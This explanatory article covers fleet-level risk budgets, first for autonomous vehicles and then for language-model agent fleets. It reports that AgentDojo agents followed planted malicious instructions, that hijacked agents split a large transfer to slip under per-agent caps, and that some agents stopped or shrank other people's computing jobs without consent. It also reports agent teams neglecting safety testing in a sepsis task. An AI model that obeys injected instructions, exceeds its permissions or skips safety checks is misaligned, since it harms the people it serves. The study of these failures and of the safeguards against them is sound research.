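The split that saves 6.6 minutes a day therefore takes more than twice as many rounds to verify. B would need 27 years at one round a day.

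## How are risk budgets set for fleets of autonomous vehicles?

Every method for dividing a risk budget starts from a total that someone has chosen. For self-driving vehicles on public roads, regulators and manufacturers usually choose a rate, such as deaths per hour of driving, so the number of people the fleet harms depends on how much it drives.

### A rate budget and a count budget

A rate budget limits harm per hour or per mile. A count budget limits the total harm the whole fleet may do in a period such as a year. If N vehicles each drive h hours a year and cause r deaths per hour on average, then

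expected deaths a year = N × h × r.

A fixed rate lets expected deaths grow with the fleet, as the earlier limit on a fleet's average does. A fixed limit of B expected deaths a year works like the earlier limit on the sum and reduces each vehicle's permitted rate to B/(N × h).

A widely used figure is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, or one death in ten million hours. A robotaxi that drives 5,000 hours a year, or nearly 14 hours a day, would cause a death once in 2,000 years at that rate. A fleet of 5,000 would cause 2.5 deaths a year on average:

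| Vehicles | Hours a year | Expected deaths a year at 10⁻⁷ per hour | Permitted rate per hour if the limit is one expected death a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.5 million | 0.25 | 4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5,000 | 25 million | 2.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 50,000 | 250 million | 25 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

A count budget can lead to more deaths if the vehicles are safer than the drivers they replace. Suppose human drivers cause two deaths per ten million hours on the same routes, and robotaxis cause one. Replacing 5,000 human-driven cars would cut expected deaths from 5 to 2.5 a year. A count budget of one death a year would limit the fleet to 2,000 vehicles and leave 3,000 human drivers on the road, for an expected total of four deaths a year.

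The count budget helps if the estimated rate is badly wrong. If the robotaxis cause ten deaths per ten million hours, the full fleet causes 25 deaths a year, while the smaller fleet and the remaining human drivers together cause 13. Count budgets are therefore most useful early, when nobody knows the true rate.

### The European figure

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires manufacturers to define their own criteria for acceptable risk. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an "indicative" criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

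The footnote still stands after March 2026, when the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) changed several definitions and some of the assessment rules and added an annex on automated parking.

According to guidance from JRC, the European Commission's research centre, the figure comes from combined accident data for EU roads. Those data include crashes by drunk and exhausted drivers. The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider how competent and careful drivers perform, where data exist. JRC concedes that the figure does not account for this and suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time.

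In *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk*, Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found the same comparison in how the EU regulation and a related UN one define "unreasonable" risk. Under both, a risk is unreasonable if it is higher overall than with a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle, though neither text defines risk itself. This is a rate budget, since a company with 50 cars has to pass the same comparison as one with 50,000.

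### How manufacturers justify a limit

Engineering standards leave much of the choice to manufacturers too. ISO 26262, the main standard for faults in vehicle electronics, grades hazards from A to D and prescribes stricter measures for higher grades. The grade depends on how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and whether the people involved can control it. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Risk Management Core* that the standard never gives an explicit level of acceptable risk. A human driver's abilities provide a reference point for driver assistance, but a driverless car needs a separate one.

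ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the sensors or software cannot handle a situation. It requires manufacturers to set criteria for the remaining risk and lists several ways to justify them, which Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise. The last column of this table is an inference from how each test works:

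| Rationale | What the manufacturer has to show | Effect of a larger fleet |
|---|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Further safety measures would cost far more than they are worth | Stricter, because more vehicles share the cost of developing each measure |
| Minimal endogenous mortality (MEM) | The vehicles add very little to the death rate of the age group least likely to die | Stricter, because each resident meets more of the vehicles |
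| Positive risk balance | The vehicles prevent more harm than they cause | None, if both grow together |
| At least as good overall (GAME or GAMAB, from the French) | The vehicles are at least as safe as a comparable existing system | None, if the comparison uses rates |

Comparisons with human drivers usually rely on one of the last two rationales. Betschinske and colleagues work through an example from the standard, in which an emergency brake sometimes stops the car needlessly and the car behind may hit it. The manufacturer divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If drivers cover 600 billion kilometres and have 300,000 such collisions, there is one every 2 million kilometres, so the brake is allowed to stop the car needlessly at most once every 2 million kilometres.

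This limit is cautious because many needless stops do not lead to a collision. If only one in ten did, the manufacturer could argue for a limit of one needless stop every 200,000 kilometres.

### Effectively No Fleet Incidents

Betschinske and colleagues know of only one rationale beyond those in the standard, Effectively No Fleet Incidents (ENFLI), which Stellet and colleagues proposed in 2023. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* explains the reason for it with a calculation. If 100,000 private cars each use a driver assistance system for 1,000 hours over their lives, then even at 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a hundred times stricter than the European figure, the fleet has almost a 10 per cent chance of at least one death. According to Fraunhofer, such rates do not fit the field records of mature safety-critical systems in cars.

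ENFLI requires critical events to be so unlikely that nobody expects even one across the whole fleet over the product's life. If the designer interprets this as 0.01 expected events over 100 million hours, the permitted rate is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. If the company sells ten times as many cars, the permitted rate falls to 10⁻¹¹ per hour.

The events are violations of safety goals, such as "the car must not brake without cause", whether or not anyone gets hurt. More dangerous violations count for more. In the simplest version, a violation at grade D of ISO 26262 counts as one event, and a violation at each lower grade counts a tenth as much as one at the grade above. If grade B violations were the only hazard in the example, the budget would allow them at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

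These weights are a weak point because the grades often reflect the worst outcome a fault could cause, while the count should use the average outcome. Fraunhofer allows for finer weights based on expert judgement, but accepts that the method may be unusable where experts cannot justify a weight.

### From an accident rate to a single encounter

A limit in deaths per hour does not tell engineers how well a car must brake when a pedestrian steps into the road. The Quantitative Risk Norm fills this gap. Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues (2022), in *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases*, apply it to pedestrians:

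1. Sort the accidents by severity. For pedestrians, this depends mainly on the speed of impact.
2. Set a norm for each class, which is the shortest acceptable average time between such accidents. Krook and colleagues base theirs on Swedish injury data.
3. Estimate how often a car encounters a pedestrian in its path on each type of road.
4. Divide the permitted accident frequency by the encounter frequency. The result is the permitted probability of an impact per encounter.
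5. Estimate the car's real probability in simulation, and make it drive more slowly if the probability is too high.

On urban roads with traffic at 70 kilometres an hour, the example assumes one encounter every 10,000 hours. The norm allows one impact at 10 to 20 kilometres an hour every million hours, so the permitted probability is

(1/1,000,000) ÷ (1/10,000) = 1 per cent.

In the example, a car that starts braking from 60 kilometres an hour has a 5 per cent chance of such an impact. It would hit a pedestrian at that speed every 200,000 hours, which is five times the allowed rate, so it is not allowed to drive at 60 on this road.

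The same division gives the permitted probabilities for other urban roads:

| Impact speed (km/h) | Norm: at most one per | Road at 30 km/h | Road at 50 km/h | Road at 70 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 100,000 hours | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10–20 | 1 million hours | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 20–30 | 10 million hours | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 30–40 | 100 million hours | – | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Over 40 | 1 billion hours | – | 0.0001% | 0.001% |

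Slower roads have stricter limits per encounter because cars encounter pedestrians there more often. A fleet that moves from a quiet suburb to a busy centre can therefore exceed its risk norm even if its cars brake as well as before.

Krook and colleagues then divide the permitted probability among sensing, planning and braking. A mathematical proof shows that the car hits nobody as long as all three parts work as the model assumes. By the union bound, the chance of an impact is at most the sum of the parts' failure probabilities. The proof also assumes a maximum pedestrian speed. The example includes no evidence for this limit, so a child on a bicycle might exceed it.

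These norms are rate budgets. In a year, a fleet of 5,000 vehicles driving a total of 25 million hours could hit 250 pedestrians at under 10 kilometres an hour and another 25 at 10 to 20, and still meet every norm in the first two rows. If the fleet grew tenfold, the designer would have to divide every permitted probability in the table by ten to keep those totals fixed.

### The fleet has to supply its own evidence

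Whatever limit a manufacturer chooses, it has to show that its vehicles meet it. The test used earlier for missions, a long enough run without a failure, also works for hours of driving. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, the number of failure-free hours needed is

−ln(α) / permitted rate,

where α is the accepted chance that a vehicle that misses the limit passes anyway. For 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and α at 5 per cent, this comes to about 30 million hours. A hundred test vehicles at 5,000 hours a year would need 60 years. A commercial fleet of 5,000 would need 14 months, but by then it is already exposing the public to the risk under test.

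A fleet exactly at the limit would expect three deaths during the test. Fleets well within the limit can also fail it:

| True rate per hour | Expected deaths in 30 million hours | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 | 5% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.5 | 22% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.3 | 74% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.03 | 97% |

A manufacturer can decide in advance to allow one death during the test, which raises the required testing to 47 million hours. Betschinske and colleagues point out that the manufacturer cannot extend the test after a death, because that would give unsafe vehicles more chances to pass.

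A fleet cannot drive enough to provide this kind of evidence for ENFLI. If the limit is 0.01 expected events over the fleet's lifetime, showing with 95 per cent confidence that the fleet meets it takes 300 times as much driving as the fleet will ever do.

Engineers can save time by staging encounters with a hazard on a test track or in a simulator, or by replaying recorded ones. If a car encounters the hazard once every 1,000 hours, a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour permits one failure in 10,000 encounters. Demonstrating that takes about 30,000 encounters without a failure, which would require 30 million hours on the road. The staged encounters have to resemble real ones, however. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and concluded that none could fully replace it.

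Whether a budget is set per mile or per hour also affects how strict it is. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, cite a requirement of 275 million miles without a death to match the average American driver, who has about one fatal accident per 100 million miles. At 10 miles an hour, a limit of one death per 100 million miles equals 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. At 30 miles an hour, the same hourly limit allows only one death per 300 million miles, so it is three times stricter than the per-mile limit.

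### Growing on a clean record

Bishop and colleagues propose a way to start before all this evidence exists. The operator shows that the fleet will probably have no mishap during a limited period, instead of proving a very low accident rate. If that period passes safely, it justifies a longer one. The operator decides what counts as a mishap, such as any crash with an injury.

Before the calculation, engineers need to estimate only the probability that the vehicles' design has no dangerous fault. Suppose they put this at 92 per cent after reviews and tests. The method assumes the least favourable value for how often a fault would cause a mishap, so they don't have to estimate that. If the fleet has had no mishap so far, it may then drive five times as much as it already has, with 95 per cent confidence that it will have none during that further driving.

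The least favourable fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but likely to appear soon. Here, it would have had about a 31 per cent chance of causing a mishap in the driving already done. The clean record lowers the probability that such a fault exists from 8 to 5.7 per cent. If it does exist, a further five times as much driving has an 84 per cent chance of exposing it. The overall risk is 84 per cent of 5.7 per cent, or 4.8 per cent, which is just within the permitted 5.

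How long the permission lasts depends on how quickly the fleet grows. The table shows the period covered after one year without a mishap, at 95 per cent confidence:

| Initial confidence that there is no fault | Fleet of constant size | Fleet with steady production |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 years | 0.1 years |
| 82% | 1 year | 0.4 years |
| 92% | 5 years | 1.45 years |
| 95% | 100 years | 9 years |

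In the last row, the clean year adds almost nothing to engineers' confidence. To reach 95 per cent confidence in a hundred times as much driving, they must have been about 95 per cent sure before the first trip.

If vehicles are produced at a constant rate, the size of the fleet grows in proportion to time, and its total driving grows with the square of time. A fleet that is allowed to drive another five times its past total can reach six times that total, which happens when the fleet is √6, or about 2.45, times its current age. A one-year-old fleet can therefore drive for about another 1.45 years, whatever the rate of production.

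By the same reasoning, a longer clean record doesn't extend how far ahead a steadily doubling fleet has permission to operate. Six times the past total is about 2.6 doublings, so a fleet that doubles every six months always has permission for about the next 15 months.

A sudden jump in production can quickly use up a fleet's permitted driving. In one example, five pilot vehicles run for two years without a mishap, and those 120 vehicle-months justify another 600. The five vehicles alone could continue for ten years. If a factory starts adding ten vehicles a month, the 600 vehicle-months last only ten months. If it instead adds three a month for the first year and ten a month after that, the permitted driving always covers at least the next 15 months.

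The assumption of no dangerous fault suits a truck in a mine better than a car in a city. For public roads, Bishop and colleagues start from 80 per cent confidence that accidents occur at most once per 100 million kilometres. If the operator accepts a 10 per cent chance of a mishap at each stage, the fleet may drive up to three times as much in the next stage as it has driven in total so far. The fleet can grow from one test vehicle in the first month to three in the second and nine in the third. After those 13 vehicle-months, the nine vehicles can continue for another 4.3 months. This approximation holds only for the early stages, up to about 100 vehicle-months.

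The 10 per cent applies to each stage separately, so the total risk over all the stages can be higher. In this example it can reach about 20 per cent, which is the initial chance that the vehicles miss the safety target.

The argument holds only if future driving resembles past driving. A company that updates its software every few weeks has to explain why the old record still applies. A clean record on city streets also provides little evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars entered closed lanes.

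### How regulators and companies limit growth in 2026

European law limits the number of new fully automated vehicles as well as their risk. These vehicles can get exemptions from some approval rules only if the manufacturer registers no more than 1,500 of each type in the EU per year. If each vehicle operates for 5,000 hours a year and causes 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, 1,500 vehicles would cause an average of 0.75 deaths a year. The cap applies only to new registrations, so after five years at the maximum, a manufacturer could have 7,500 vehicles of one type on the road, with 3.75 expected deaths a year. A company with several types could have more. The cap therefore slows a fleet's growth but does not limit its total size.

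In March 2026 the European Commission began to lift this cap on vehicle numbers, starting with cars that park themselves. It instead limits where these cars can park themselves and sets a maximum speed of 30 kilometres an hour while they do so. They must also avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path.

California regulates autonomous vehicles through permits from its motor vehicle department and public utilities commission. SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* criticises these rules for allowing rapid growth without enough transparency, performance standards or means of managing public risk. It proposes a permit system based on safety.

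Companies also set conditions for their own expansion. Waymo (2025) uses twelve readiness criteria to guide each decision to deploy. They cover performance in the planned location, known risks, and whether the company can detect new risks through monitoring. Waymo argues that no single measure can capture the safety of an autonomous vehicle, so it combines measurements with qualitative judgement. This approach can account for factors that Bishop and colleagues' formula leaves out, such as a change of city, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

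### The record so far

Published comparisons with human drivers favour Waymo. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, compared crash rates over about 50 million of Waymo's driverless miles. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68 per cent fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

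In September, Waymo published its own figures for 271 million driverless miles. It reported 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82 per cent, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,026 for human drivers over the same distance. For serious crashes, the reduction was 95 per cent, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

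Such comparisons are hard to make fairly. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, objects that crash data on autonomous vehicles are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Many of human drivers' minor crashes also go unreported, so researchers have to estimate the human rate or compare only crashes serious enough to appear in both sets of records.

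The figure of 841 also assumes that people would otherwise have driven the same miles. If some passengers would have taken a train or stayed home, their trips added risk to the roads, and the true number of crashes avoided is lower.

There is much less evidence on deaths. At one death per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's distance. A fleet no safer than the average driver would have a 7 per cent chance of driving that far without a death, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of 95 per cent confidence that Waymo's fleet is safer. The software also changed over those miles, so not all of them are evidence about the current version.

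The total number of crashes can rise even if the rate falls. If Waymo drove ten times as far at the same rate, it would have about 1,850 injury crashes instead of 185. This would not affect compliance with a rate budget, but a city with a count budget would have stopped the expansion long before Waymo reached that total.

### When a good average hides a bad place

A fleet-wide average can also hide a place where the vehicles do worse. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) identified Austin as the exception in the IIHS results.

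An average crash rate can hide a much higher rate in one city. As an invented example, suppose 4 million of Waymo's 50 million miles were in a city where its cars crashed five times per million miles, 23 per cent more often than the human drivers in the study. If the cars crashed 0.96 times per million miles everywhere else, the overall rate would still be 1.28 and the headline figure a 68 per cent reduction.

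The same can happen to a group of people. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a vehicle safety newsletter article, calls such concentrations of harm "risk hot spots" and predicts that they will hinder public acceptance, especially if they affect vulnerable groups. The article points out that the industry already uses this argument against human drivers when it advertises that computers never drive drunk. Computer drivers may have their own hot spots, such as running red lights or failing to yield to pedestrians.

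Waymo's figures suggest that crash reductions were larger than average for pedestrians and cyclists as a whole, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. But these are broad groups, and a good result for pedestrians overall could still include a bad one for children or wheelchair users.

EU law addresses part of this problem. When harm to someone is unavoidable, the software may not weigh lives by personal characteristics or prioritize people inside the vehicle over people outside. This rule applies to individual decisions and doesn't limit where harm accumulates over a year. The indicative limit of 10⁻⁷ is an aggregate, so a fleet could meet it even if all its victims lived in one district.

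A regulator could set a separate limit for each district or group, much as the Quantitative Risk Norm sets one for each type of accident, but it would be hard to show that a fleet meets these limits. Suppose 1 per cent of a fleet's driving takes place near schools. Showing that this driving meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour requires 30 million hours near schools without a death. The fleet would have to drive 3 billion hours overall, which would take 5,000 vehicles 120 years.

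Checking many groups also produces false alarms. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers in each of 20 districts, a test with a 5 per cent error rate will wrongly flag one of them on average. A stricter test would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems.

Setting a separate limit for each district is practical if the regulator counts events more frequent than deaths. Cars fail to yield to pedestrians far more often than they kill them, so a few months of data may be enough to compare districts. The regulator then needs evidence that failures to yield predict injuries, and reports from the company of where each failure happened.

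## Can one running account keep a fleet of software agents within a risk limit?

Software agents have to go through other programs to pay a bill, delete a file or send a message, so one of those programs can keep a running total of the fleet's risk and block an action before it happens. With robotaxis, a city usually learns that one has endangered someone only after the event.

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) proposes one running account for a fleet of agents built on language models. In its example, a company has fifty purchasing agents, one for each product line. Each may order up to $50,000 at a time, with a limit on how often. The company accepts up to $250,000 of unrecoverable loss in a trading day. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for every agent to buy at once. Fifty orders at the cap total $2.5 million, although no agent has broken a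 rule.

### Charging for what nobody can undo

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler charge the account for the loss likely to remain from each action after refunds, resale and other recovery, rather than for the face value of the order. A draft order that an agent can cancel for free therefore counts for less than a signed long-term contract of the same value. Since nobody knows the loss in advance, they use its 95th percentile, the amount that the actual loss exceeds one time in twenty.

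In their simulation, the company recovers 75 per cent of an order's value on average, and the 95th percentile of the unrecovered part is 52 per cent. The charge is therefore

0.52 × the value of the order.

A $15,000 order costs the budget $7,800, about twice its average loss of $3,750.

Every charge goes to three nested accounts, which belong to the agent, to the workflow it is part of, and to the owner of the whole fleet. Suppose an agent proposes that $15,000 order when the accounts look like this:

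| Account | Limit | Already used or reserved | With the new charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $20,000 | $5,000 | $12,800 |
| Workflow | $100,000 | $80,000 | $87,800 |
| Owner | $250,000 | $245,000 | $252,800 |

The order fits the first two accounts but would take the owner's account over its limit, so the program rejects it. If all three had room, the program would reserve $7,800 in each before the agent could act. The reservations become permanent when the order goes through and lapse if the agent cancels.

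The program checks the balance and reserves the risk in one indivisible step, so two agents cannot both claim the last $10,000. Without such a step, Heng's three-agent team usually exceeded its allowance of command runs, even when the agents could see the live count.

Agents also don't decide how much of the risk budget an action uses. A trusted register identifies each action from the tool and the request, so a hijacked agent cannot pass off a nonrefundable payment as refundable. If the register cannot identify an action, the program treats it as whichever possible type uses the most budget.

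The term "irreversibility budget" comes from *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), a proposal for military AI agents. Developers score every action from 0 to 1 for irreversibility, the scores are added up, and a commander has to authorise any total above the limit. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler consider simple addition adequate for a few closely supervised actions, but not for a dense fleet whose agents may split up their orders or all lose money for the same reason.

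### Individual caps against a shared account

The simulated trading day has 1,000 time steps. Agents propose about 24 routine orders in a day and about 125 more in the 50 steps after the price alert. The fleet exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs with individual caps only, but never with the shared account.

The next table gives the average loss as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance:

| Agents | Individual caps only | Shared account |
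|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

The second column grows because the tolerance stays at $250,000 for every fleet size. If the company instead set the tolerance at $5,000 per agent, the ratio would stay at 2.4. The figure of 48 applies to a company that expands its fleet twentyfold without changing its caps or its tolerance.

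The 0.48 follows from the charge. A full account of $250,000 holds orders worth about $481,000, which lose a quarter of their value on average. That loss is about $120,000, or 0.48 of the account.

Dividing the tolerance equally among the agents beforehand would also keep the fleet within it, but each agent would get only $5,000 of risk a day. A typical order needs $7,800 of risk, so most agents could not place one. A shared account lets busy agents use the risk that less active ones leave unused, much as risk allocation does for robots.

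### Why stopping after a loss is too late

A circuit breaker is simpler, since it stops every agent once the recorded loss reaches the limit. In the simulation, when the breaker had instant information, the loss ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, which many companies would accept. When the information was delayed by 50 steps, the loss ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker.

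The burst lasts 50 steps, so nearly all the orders have gone out by the time the delayed breaker trips. A lower threshold would not help much, because the agents add about twice the tolerance during the burst, so the breaker would have to trip on routine orders before the alert. Real delays could be much longer than the burst, because a company learns what it cannot recover only after trying to return or resell the goods.

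The trading firm Knight Capital suffered a loss of this kind on 1 August 2012. According to the US securities regulator's announcement of the firm's penalty (SEC, 2013), new code triggered an old, defective function in the firm's order router, which could then no longer detect when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million.

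An internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Knight's risk controls could not block new orders once the firm as a whole had passed its capital limit, and the account that received the unwanted shares was not linked to the automatic checks on total exposure. A firm-wide account would have stopped the router early if every order had needed a reservation in it.

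*One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports a VentureBeat survey in which 21 per cent of companies could not stop a runaway agent's spending in real time, which means they lacked even a breaker.

### What the limit costs

During the burst, the shared account let through only about 17 of the 125 proposed orders, or 14 per cent. Routine orders before the alert all went through, but those after it had to wait until the budget refilled. The simulation does not count what the company loses by missing the chance to buy, which could be a lot of money if the price really was about to rise.

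The basic rule is also first come, first served, so an order that saves the company $10,000 gets no priority over one that saves $100. In Ono and Williams's market, by contrast, robots with more to gain get a larger share of the allowed risk.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested several ways to reduce these costs:

- A person or office could approve up to 50 exceptional actions per period, recorded in a separate account. This restored 93 per cent of the activity after the burst and added $75,000 of approved exposure.
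- Limiting a rogue workflow to 60 per cent of the budget raised the share of work that an innocent workflow could complete from 48 to 89 per cent.
- Doubling the budget let through more of the burst, but losses then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33 per cent of runs.

An attacker can deliberately use up the budget. In one test, hijacked agents split a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the individual cap. The individual caps stopped none of it, while the shared account let through $459,000, however small the orders were. That amount used almost the whole budget, so the attack also blocked honest agents for the rest of the period. Capping each agent at 5 per cent of the budget reduced the stolen amount to $200,000. An attacker can steal more by waiting for the budget to refill, and 72 per cent of the money got through when the attack was spread over three periods.

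### When the charge is wrong

The program can guarantee that the charges stay within the budget, but this keeps losses within it only if the charges are correct. Setting every charge at half its correct value led to excessive losses in 32 per cent of runs. Halving the charges has the same effect as doubling the budget, which is why the two figures nearly match. With halved charges, the orders in a full account lose 0.96 times the tolerance on average, so losses exceed the tolerance on a slightly unlucky day.

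Charges that are too high are easier to detect than charges that are too low. At four times the correct charge, the fleet completed only 5 per cent of the proposed business by value, which operators would notice quickly. When charges are too low, the fleet appears well run until the losses arrive.

Losses can also rise together. In another test, the price alert cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent, as might happen if fifty agents bought the same goods and later had to sell them in the same falling market. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs, even though the account still showed the fleet within its budget.

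This failure occurred because the burst made the average order lose 75 per cent of its value, more than the 52 per cent charge. Correlation alone does not explain it. If all orders recovered the same fraction on any given day, and that fraction varied from day to day as the charge assumes, a full account would exceed the tolerance only one day in twenty.

Raising the charge during a burst works only if the program detects the burst almost immediately. A delay of five steps still led to excessive losses in 39 per cent of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than no detection. This is because agents propose about 2.5 orders per step during the burst and the account has room for about 17, so it fills up in roughly seven steps.

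These failures are more informative than the account's perfect record when the charges were correct. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler calculated the charges from the same distribution that later produced the losses, so a working account could hardly have failed. The simulation shows that reserving in advance can limit the total, that individual caps cannot, and which errors in the charges do the most harm, but it cannot show whether anyone can set the right charges for real actions.

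Checking a charge requires data on settled losses. By the earlier formula for calibration runs, a company needs 59 independent cases to be 95 per cent confident that its largest recorded loss is at least as high as the 95th percentile. A purchasing department might collect that many small orders in a few days, but collecting as many long-term contracts could take years. Fifty orders affected by the same price spike do not count as fifty independent cases.

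Some harms, such as a leaked customer file or an hour without service, have no obvious dollar value, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler suggest that some fleets may need several budgets at once. They have not yet built the account into a working system. Their test version took 2.6 microseconds per reservation, but it ran in one computer's memory and would have lost its balances in a crash.

### Do agents really act at the same time?

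The price alert is an assumption, so Mohammadi and Bindschaedler looked for similar behaviour in 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of language-model agents, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, several agents attempt the same task. The task affected which outside action they took, such as paying or deleting, far more than the agent did. This is unsurprising, since agents asked to arrange the same refund should all take the same action.

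AgentDojo provides stronger evidence because its agents worked on different tasks. Testers planted a malicious instruction in material the agents would read, such as an email. For the 35 instructions with at least 20 runs each, an average of 84 per cent of the agents took the same kind of outside action, and the lowest figure was 48 per cent. These kinds are broad, such as "send" and "update", so some of the agreement may come from the agents' ordinary work.

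The recorded runs support the claim that one trigger can set off many agents. They don't show whether recovery falls at the same time, and that combination caused the 59 per cent failure rate. A shared account that deducts the right amount of risk for each action can cope with a hundred agents all trying to draw on it.

Fleets may not become more varied as models improve. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each decision that responded to the gap between price and true value, then compared the remainder across models. More capable pairs of models agreed more closely, and sharing a developer made no significant difference. Averaging over any number of models still left about half the variance of a single model. The trend is tentative because the study covered only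 seven models, but it suggests that buying agents from several companies may spread risk less than a buyer expects.

Agreement among agents can also help, as in a simulated market where adding language-model traders brought the price closer to the true value. But when every trader read the same false commentary, the pricing error in a market of only language-model traders was five to seven times the baseline.

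Agents can also agree because they copy each other. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without a count of earlier agents' recommendations. Seeing the counts moved most models much further from their independent choices than it had moved people in a similar experiment. The effect was smaller in models with higher scores on a general intelligence index.

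A little randomness can keep agents from all making the same choice, as Dimakopoulou and Van Roy's seeds did for exploring agents. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that had to split between two options. To finish all eight jobs, a group needed at least six requests for option A and two for option B. When each agent received a different random number, total requests for A hardly changed, but the choices within groups became mixed, and nine of 24 groups finished every job. Purchasing agents might use such numbers to decide how long to wait after an alert, which would give the program more time to raise its charges, but nobody has tested this.

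### Safe agents in unsafe groups

A shared account can limit only actions that have been assigned a risk. But a team can also cause harm by omission, such as when none of its members tests the finished product.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked language-model agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because even treating only 27 of the 28 sepsis patients in the test and sending the other 73 people home would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

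Sometimes one agent did all the work. In the other runs, a manager divided it among eight programmers, all using the same model. A second task was to recommend news articles, where popular articles were mostly misinformation. The table shows by how many percentage points the team's safety score was lower than the single agent's, based on roughly 30 runs for each arrangement:

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommendations free of misinformation |
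|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |

The most capable model, Mythos Preview, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. An operator therefore cannot predict a team's safety from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task. Because the goals conflicted, the teams scored lower on safety but achieved lower costs or more views. In the worst case, this compromise meant missing 16 or 17 more sepsis patients out of 28.

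Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Team members tested the complete program less often, and when they saw that it missed patients, they more often left the problem to somebody else. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap on the sepsis task, but only 16 per cent on the news task. The experimenters observed these behaviours but did not control them, so the percentages do not prove that the behaviours caused the gap.

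Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent that was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. On average, this more than closed the gap on the sepsis task and closed about two thirds of it on the news task. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

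Agents that work for different people may also have different goals. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared such groups with a single coordinator serving everyone, in 77 scenarios. In one setting, the agents of 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64 per cent of the best possible value. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent when they could exchange messages and 7 per cent when they could not.

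Many agents in the larger groups never acted. With GPT-5.6-sol, the share that acted fell from 82 per cent in groups of four to 25 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run. A spending limit would not have prevented either problem, because it caps the total but does not allocate that total among the agents. Adding a lead agent told to put the most valuable jobs first raised the performance of the groups of four and eight above the coordinator's.

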